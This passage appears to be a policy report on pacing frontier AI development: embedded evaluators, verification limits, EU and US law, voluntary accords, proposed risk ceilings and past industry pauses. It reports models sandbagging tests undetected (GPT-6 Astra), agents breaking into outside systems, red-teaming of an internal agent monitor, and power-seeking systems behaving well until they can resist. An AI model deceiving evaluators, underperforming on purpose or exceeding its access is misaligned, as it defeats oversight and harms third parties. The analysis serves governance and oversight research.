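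### Evaluators with a desk inside

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have employee-like access to a developer. Amodei gave them three jobs in his September essay: checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess alignment in both finished models and their training processes. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to pace.

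Anthropic's first team with this level of access started in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may otherwise talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

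Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set out beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators, between METR and SecureBio, will receive more information than SecureBio and won't need approval.

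OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but says the access is "nothing like employee level".

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and test whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
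| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks | Covers one run; OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the insides of models to help monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

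These evaluators could find faults that OpenAI would otherwise miss. They are less useful to a rival that wants to know whether OpenAI is keeping a promise. As thezvi observes, none of the four has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. They also have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company limits whom they may talk to. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

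By December 2026, Anthropic had given one team nearly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI had begun narrower pilots. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced anything comparable, though Google and Meta had given METR access to internal models for its earlier report.

#### What an evaluator can confirm

A team like METR's could easily check some promises. If it could read usage records and talk to researchers, it could find out whether Anthropic was keeping its new models out of capability research for the promised 14 days. With the same access, it could also confirm that a training run had stopped, or compare the best internal model with the best public one.

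Confirming that a model is safe is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to seize control. Evaluators are therefore still doing research, and two competent teams could reach different conclusions.

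Evaluators can nevertheless show that a company's argument is weak. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its risks from automated research were low, and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support it. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered too small and too coarse to establish much about the overall risk. In November METR wrote that Anthropic's public report for August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish says the work behind that finding was separate from the embedded evaluators, but it shows that deep access can add to a company's own account.

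Targeted tests can also give clear results. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. An outsider can quickly refute a false claim that a monitor catches a particular kind of attack, but not a false claim that the model would never try one.

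#### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, since both kinds of examiner work among the people they check and can ask for internal records. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison otherwise counts against Anthropic. He is quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners with decades of practice to draw on. Six people with an employee's access also receive the large volume of documents an employee does, so Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

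A bank examiner also works for a public authority that can order the bank to change. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that an embedded evaluator can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They want an outside supervisor with the authority to halt work, and they want that authority used or tested before anyone relies on it. They also note that banking supervision began by agreement among the banks, long before statutes made it binding. A voluntary arrangement among developers could also become binding later, but until then they can withdraw just when acting on a finding would be expensive.

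#### Who pays, and who chooses

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donor funding protects its income if it criticises a company it evaluates. But it still needs companies to give it access, and they choose their evaluators.

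Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. But it will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture could be useful as a paid consultant, but rivals would have little reason to rely on what it says about Anthropic.

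Goodfire's case raises a similar doubt. According to thezvi, The Information reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much like an ordinary contract. If companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, a company couldn't reward a mild report with more work. Nobody has set up such a fund for frontier developers.

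Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Without candid employees to guide them, evaluators may not know which documents to read, even if they have access to all of them.

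### What shows from outside the building

Developers can watch for rivals' very large training runs even without inside access. These runs need data centres with many thousands of chips, whose construction and electricity supply are hard to hide from satellites, suppliers and local officials. A developer that broke a promise not to build a bigger cluster would probably get caught. But a data centre training a new model can look much like one serving customers, and a developer could switch between the two without changing the building.

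Outsiders therefore can't easily see how a company divides its computing power, which is what Gan's common rule would limit. An embedded evaluator could check this from internal records without publishing any research findings.

Research ideas are even harder to observe. A better training method may fit in a few pages of code, and its inventor can test it on a small part of the company's chips while the rest serve customers as usual. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to staff using it as a research assistant. Someone who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the acceleration.

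An agreement could avoid some of this by limiting results instead of research. Every month, a trusted evaluator could test each company's best internal model and publish only whether it was above or below an agreed level. Rivals would learn within weeks if a company had exceeded that level, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to, but would learn almost nothing about how. A developer could still evade the test by hiding its best model from the evaluator or telling the model to underperform. GPT-6 Astra has already underperformed on instruction without being detected.

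## Can governments decide when a model may be used?

An outside evaluator can report that a developer has passed an agreed level of capability, but only the developer or a public authority can stop the work. Under a legal gate, the authority decides whether the work may continue. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a complete legal gate for frontier models, although each has some power to take a model off the market.

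### What changes when waiting is compulsory

In the earlier example of two companies competing for a market worth 100, hurrying was worth 26 more to each company than being careful, whatever its rival did. A law can make being careful the better choice if the average penalty for hurrying is more than 26. If the authorities catch half of all breaches, the penalty for each breach they catch has to exceed 52. Both companies are then careful, and both expect to earn more than if they had raced. A company that competes as hard as it can may therefore still sincerely want a law that restrains everyone.

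Requiring an authority's approval before a model is used also replaces the developers' estimates of the danger with the authority's. Without this requirement, the most optimistic of the leading developers sets the pace for the others. The change is an improvement if the authority is better informed than that developer or has less to gain from a release. But the authority's mistakes apply to every developer, and if it wrongly approves a training method, they may all adopt it.

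A statute would also remove most of the antitrust problem with a shared pause. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to pace development, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Amodei had written in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

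### What the law allows now

The European Union comes closest to having a general power over releases. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the Union. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

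This power works more like a product recall, because a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. It also applies only to models on the market. Springlex's annotated copy of the text, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making a model available as supplying it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A model that an American company uses only for its own research is therefore probably not covered, however capable it is.

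American states have focused on disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. California also requires developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An official who reads an alarming summary can ask questions, and the attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks the disclosure rules, but neither can order the company to stop using the model.

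| Law | Can an authority stop a release? | Can it stop internal use? | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the Union, usually after the release | Probably not, if the company never supplies the model there | Demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Demand safety plans, incident reports and summaries of internal risk; seek fines |
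| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Demand safety plans and incident reports; seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | The same, with outside audits |
| US export controls | Only for foreign nationals, though a company may have to withdraw the model from everyone | Only for foreign employees | Restrict sales of chips |

#### The order of 12 June

The last row describes something that has already happened. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It didn't require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality.

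Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was apparently worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, a weakness Anthropic considered narrow. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the order gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

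The episode shows that a government can order a leading model out of use, and that the developer can comply, within hours. But export controls are far from a legal gate. They didn't bind Anthropic's rivals, which could keep selling their own models. No public standard specified what Anthropic had to fix or what other companies had to avoid. The order also rested on a power over foreigners' access, so it would have been a poor tool against a model that was dangerous to everyone even when only its American developers had it.

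### The White House Accord

Ten days before that order, the president had signed an executive order setting up cybersecurity reviews of advanced models. The reviews were voluntary (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, applied the same voluntary approach to a wider range of risks.

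The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord. Each company promises four layers of control. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and a committee of independent directors will receive both sets of findings. The promises apply to training as well as deployment, so in principle they cover the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

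But each company also chooses who checks it and how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Two companies could both comply with it while one used much harder tests than the other. Nobody can enforce the agreement in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

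On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and agreed on a timetable, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will monitor alignment. By 31 January 2027, it is to put minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

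Outsiders will be able to see whether a company met these dates, which is more than the original text offered, but they will find it harder to tell whether the controls work. Nothing in the Accord limits speed, so a company could also meet every date while developing models as fast as it can. Gan's model suggests that more safety work without a speed limit would leave most of the danger in place.

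### The bills in Congress

The Accord's signatories accept that turning their promises into law may make sense over time. The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, would do part of this. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

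The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue orders to suspend or restrict a frontier developer when catastrophic risk is imminent, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That power would be much more suitable than export controls because it concerns the danger and not the user's nationality. But officials may use it too late. If Cotra and Carlsmith are right that a system seeking power would behave well until it could resist successfully, officials might see no imminent risk while they could still correct the system. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that would let the government push companies to close gaps earlier.

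Developers who broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with annual sales of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so a single continuing violation would cost it at most 1% of its sales, and it might well choose to pay. The EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of about $1.1 billion for the same company, or 11 days' sales. Neither fine is likely to outweigh a lead of several months in a market this large, so the power to suspend a developer matters more than the power to fine one.

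Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, after Democrats won majorities in both houses starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

Two other bills deal with correction more directly. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, 2026). Someone would still have to notice a problem and decide to act. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their proposal fits the view that no amount of checking would make such a system safe.

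### Amodei's five principles

In his June essay Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as his model. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's deployment, or reverse it, if the results were bad enough. By November he wanted authorities to be able to stop training and internal use as well. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, gives a full summary of the five principles in his second essay on pacing:

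1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, not only when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that carried an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
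4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Only frontier companies would have to comply. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

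#### What a waiting period does

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away, according to Freedom Bunker. The comparison is a good one, because the wait has little effect on a slow process and a large effect on a fast one. Suppose that the newest model needs T days to build a much better successor, and that the successor must then wait W days before it can start on its own successor. The number of links in the chain each year is

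365/(T + W).

| Time to build a successor | Links per year without a wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

However fast AI research becomes, a 60-day wait allows at most about six links a year, and a 90-day wait about four. In the last row, these waits would slow the large daily improvements Hammond forecasts to one every two or three months. People would have those months to study each model before it influenced the next. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26 links a year.

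The rule limits the number of links but not how much better each model is than the last. Progress would also continue during the wait, because researchers and older models could keep working. The rule's effect also depends heavily on what counts as "much more capable". If a model only has to wait when it is at least 10% better than its predecessor, a company could build a series of models that are each 9% better and never wait. To prevent this, the regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait, using a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

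The fifth principle needs such a measure even more. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. He would let an expert agency choose the thresholds, but he proposes no values and doesn't say how much safer a company must become before it may pass one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his condition as "corresponding improvements in safety and security". Since nobody has a common unit for capability and safety, the agency would have to judge how much improvement in safety corresponds to a given gain in capability.

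Zvi agrees with most of the principles but doubts that the first two would constrain companies. He expects that a company could easily write a risk assessment that satisfies the law but reveals little. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that he thinks reflects its real practice. If a government let companies deploy a model once they submitted a document, approval would depend more on the company's lawyers than on the model.

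### A ceiling on each company's risk

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in the summer of 2026, proposes that the government restrict AI companies based directly on the estimated danger of their work. Several outside assessors would get employee-level access to every frontier company. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period will cause an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company to exceed a fixed limit, such as 1% a month.

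To stay under the limit, a company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that its next steps are safe enough. It might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to the company's data centre. It would also have to convince the assessors that its managers would follow those plans. A company could earn permission to go faster by using a model design whose reasoning people can read, or by giving someone the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model.

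#### From 75% to 40%

The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with a worked example, which is also the source of Gan's 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The catastrophe in the example is an irreversible AI takeover. The safety-case regime lowers its chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that is a risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

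Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same risk r, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)⁵⁴. For that chance to be 60%, r must be just under 1%. The 75% total risk at full speed corresponds to an r of about 2.5%, so the limit would cut each company's monthly risk by more than half.

The limit is also sensitive to how long the dangerous period lasts. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the companies used that year, extending the dangerous period from 18 months to 30, a limit of 1% a month would let the total risk reach 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit a little under 0.6%.

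Both the 75% and the 40% are judgements. The project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard it is to align, and offers the numbers only as an example. It supposed that assessors had looked at the situation and thought 40% achievable, but didn't calculate how much the regime would reduce the risk. Because Gan borrowed these figures, his model doesn't independently support them. Someone who starts from a 10% chance of takeover at full speed could accept the whole design but would need quite different numbers.

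Even the improved figure is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project itself compares it with the FAA's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that rate. Even so, the project thinks companies might struggle to meet the 1% figure.

The assessors may also disagree so much that the result depends on how their estimates are weighted. If one puts a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and another at 5%, the equally weighted average is 2.6%, and the company must stop. If the first estimate gets 90% of the weight, the average is 0.68%, and the company may continue. METR's review of risks at the leading companies is the closest precedent for such an assessment, and it contains no numerical risk estimates.

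#### Rules that need less judgement

The project would therefore start with a simpler measure. The government could order companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would stop frontier training without switching off any product. A longer-lasting version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

Inspectors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, because much of the work is both. The project proposes making companies publish what they do with the 25%, with a few exceptions. Companies would then have little reason to cheat by using it for capability research, because they would pay the whole cost and share the results with their competitors.

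Another simple rule would let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. Customers would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, so the public would no longer be the last to find out what AI can do. Like his wait, the rule would have little downside if AI research sped up slowly, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming have less reason to oppose the rule.

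Under a simple rule such as a fixed share of computing power, companies would gain most of the extra time early, when models are less capable. But the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research.

### Whether the industry would write its own rules

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let incumbents write the rules and then keep other companies out.

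Amodei answers that the rules would apply only at the frontier, so a start-up that builds products on someone else's model wouldn't need a licence. This protects most small companies, but not one that hopes to catch up with Anthropic. That company would bear the heaviest burden relative to its revenue, just as it began to threaten the established developers. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% at one with sales of $500 million, the level above which an early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have applied its strictest rules.

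However, many of the people asking for a gate have no frontier model to protect. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell one, and Casar and Sanders want a ban that would hurt the leading companies most. A waiting period would also set back the company with the best model more than its competitors, so a company that only wanted to keep its lead would have little reason to ask for one.

Incumbents can profit from weak rules as well as strict ones, and the evidence is somewhat stronger for weak rules. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, despite what Amodei, its chief executive, writes. A draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws, although Amodei opposed doing so in an essay a month later. If a company helps design an approval test that is easy to pass, and then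 tells courts and customers that the government has approved its model, it gains protection without slowing down. Keeping companies liable for harm, as Amodei insists on doing, would remove part of that advantage.

### Whether an agency could do the work

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to control. For these reasons, he supported only transparency laws before 2026, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

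The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with their developers, would probably run an American gate. The June draft of the federal bill would have given the center $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale in November. The center would be examining companies that can pay its best people many times their government salary and that know their own models far better than it does.

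Licensed private testers could supply some of the expertise, and the government could revoke a tester's licence if its work proved unreliable. But a tester that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would have federal auditors report every year on whether verifiers are still independent, which might reveal a loss of independence without correcting it.

When an agency is overworked, the rule for what happens if it misses a deadline becomes very important. If a company may release its model after 90 days without an answer, a backlog reduces the approval requirement to a short delay. If the company must wait for an answer, the backlog causes an unplanned pause, and companies will press hard for exemptions. For a model that could escape correction, delaying release needlessly is a smaller mistake than allowing it without review. That probably isn't true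 for a routine update, so an agency with few staff would do better to examine a handful of the most capable models closely than to review every release.

The simple rules suit a weak agency best. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already require companies to pace their work and would need hardly any preparation to do so. An inspector with access to a company's records can count chips or check when a model finished training without judging whether the model is safe.

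### Officials who misuse the power to block

Le Pogam's main objection is about the officials who would control the off switch, not the companies. He observes that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning these officials. An administration could delay a critic's model, approve a supporter's, or demand favours in return for a licence. The June order against Anthropic shows how this could happen even if the officials had good reasons, because a company that gets no detailed explanation can't fix the fault or show that there isn't one.

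Amodei addressed part of this in his June essay. He would limit the power to block to the four named risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A law could require officials to publish their reasons, apply the same tests to every company and defend their decision in court within days. Officials might sometimes be justified in withholding details of a dangerous weakness from the public, but hardly from the company that has to fix it.

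The AI Futures Project warns that its own preferred regime is the most open to deliberate abuse, because bias in an assessor's judgement is hard to prove. A rule about computing power applies to all companies equally, and an official who lets a friend break it leaves clearer evidence. If people have reason to distrust a government, it should therefore probably use the computing-power rule, even though this cruder rule would reduce the risk less efficiently.

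### What stays outside the gate

The decision before release matters more for open-weight models, because a government can enforce a later withdrawal order only against the developer and any business that openly offers the model. A sensible approval process would require much stronger evidence before a company could publish the weights of a highly capable model.

A government can decide when a model may be used only if it has authority over the developer. If a company in another country publishes an equivalent model, Americans and Europeans can download it the same day. Domestic restrictions, like a voluntary slowdown, can then delay a dangerous ability by no more than the domestic developers' lead over foreign ones.

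A developer might also move to avoid a law, but how much it gains depends on what the law regulates. The EU's rules apply to anyone who supplies a model there, so a company that moved its offices would still have to comply or lose its European customers. A rule about training or internal use gives a government no such leverage over a company whose staff and data centres are elsewhere. Leaving isn't easy for a frontier developer, because it needs vast numbers of advanced chips, and the United States controls where many of them may go. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department also issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Similar conditions could apply to an American company that tried to train a model abroad to avoid restrictions at home.

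They would do much less about developers who are already abroad, especially those in China. The AI Futures Project would let the United States relax its limits if Chinese developers were about to take the lead. That addresses the fear of falling behind, but the limits would then be relaxed for a reason unrelated to whether the models had become safe.

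## Have commercial rivals held back in practice?

Restraint among AI developers has so far been largely voluntary. Up to December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed important work several times, usually for a few weeks and never under a common agreement. The value of each episode depends on what the company promised, what it did, what it gave up, whether outsiders could check it and whether rivals did the same.

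### Two earlier requests to stop

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They feared that researchers might accidentally create bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The moratorium had delayed a narrow range of work by about seven months.

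Nobody inspected the laboratories, but scientists had little to gain by cheating. They were rewarded for publishing their experiments, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed them. Most also relied on public grants, and none had a product to sell. These incentives soon changed. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. By early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, and one of them, at the University of California, San Francisco, committed a small breach by using a bacterial plasmid that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

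The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training all systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. No developer agreed. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a promise to pause might have changed little for his company, but he didn't make one. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

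Yet nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months. Someone who looked only at products might have concluded that the industry had paused, when it was just between releases. Most of companies' 2026 claims of restraint are hard to assess for the same reason.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy first committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards, and it made no exception for a company whose rivals were catching up.

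According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 while rivals were hurrying to release their own models. The model was almost ready when safety staff warned Dario Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he postponed the release for further tests, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

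#### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

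The difference between what Anthropic thinks all developers should have to do and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should have to make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even thieves backed by a leading state couldn't use them to cause one. Its own plan consists of security research, better records of internal development, more alignment tests and published risk reports. These steps could all help, but Anthropic could complete them and continue without having made the argument. The difference may soon matter, because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

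Anthropic did retain some conditional promises. It promises to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. If it is clearly in the lead, it also promises to delay its work until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free, as any company is, to pause whenever it sees fit.

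Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the company removed the one line that could have prevented a release and replaced it with goals it would grade itself against. Both descriptions are fair. A promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure had limited value, but while it was in place, anyone could have asked the company why it hadn't stopped.

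#### OpenAI's clause

Ten months earlier, in its April 2025 announcement of changes to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had written that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

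Suppose three companies have filters that block 99%, 95% and 80% of attempts to misuse their models. If "more protective" only means better than the company at 80%, the other two could weaken their filters to 81% and still satisfy the last condition. The third condition should prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased. The promise to announce any change is probably the most useful of the four, because it would at least let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause.

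Anthropic's conditional promises allow it to do more when others do more, while OpenAI's clause allows it to do less when others do less. Conditions like these can support restraint in the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe, where each firm would slow down if it expected the other to. But they can't start it, because if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without slowing down.

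### What developers held back in 2026

The first appeals of the year contained no commitments. In June, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that the same post listed an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. The employees' statement in July also contained no promise to slow down. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would also like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

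Developers began to hold back work only after their own agents had broken into other people's systems.

| When | What the company did | What it gave up | What outsiders could check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | Weeks of progress on its next models | Little beyond the company's own account | Anthropic announced a similar pause two weeks later |
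| August, Anthropic | Paused training of some unreleased models | Several weeks of that training | Little beyond the company's own account | OpenAI had already resumed its largest run |
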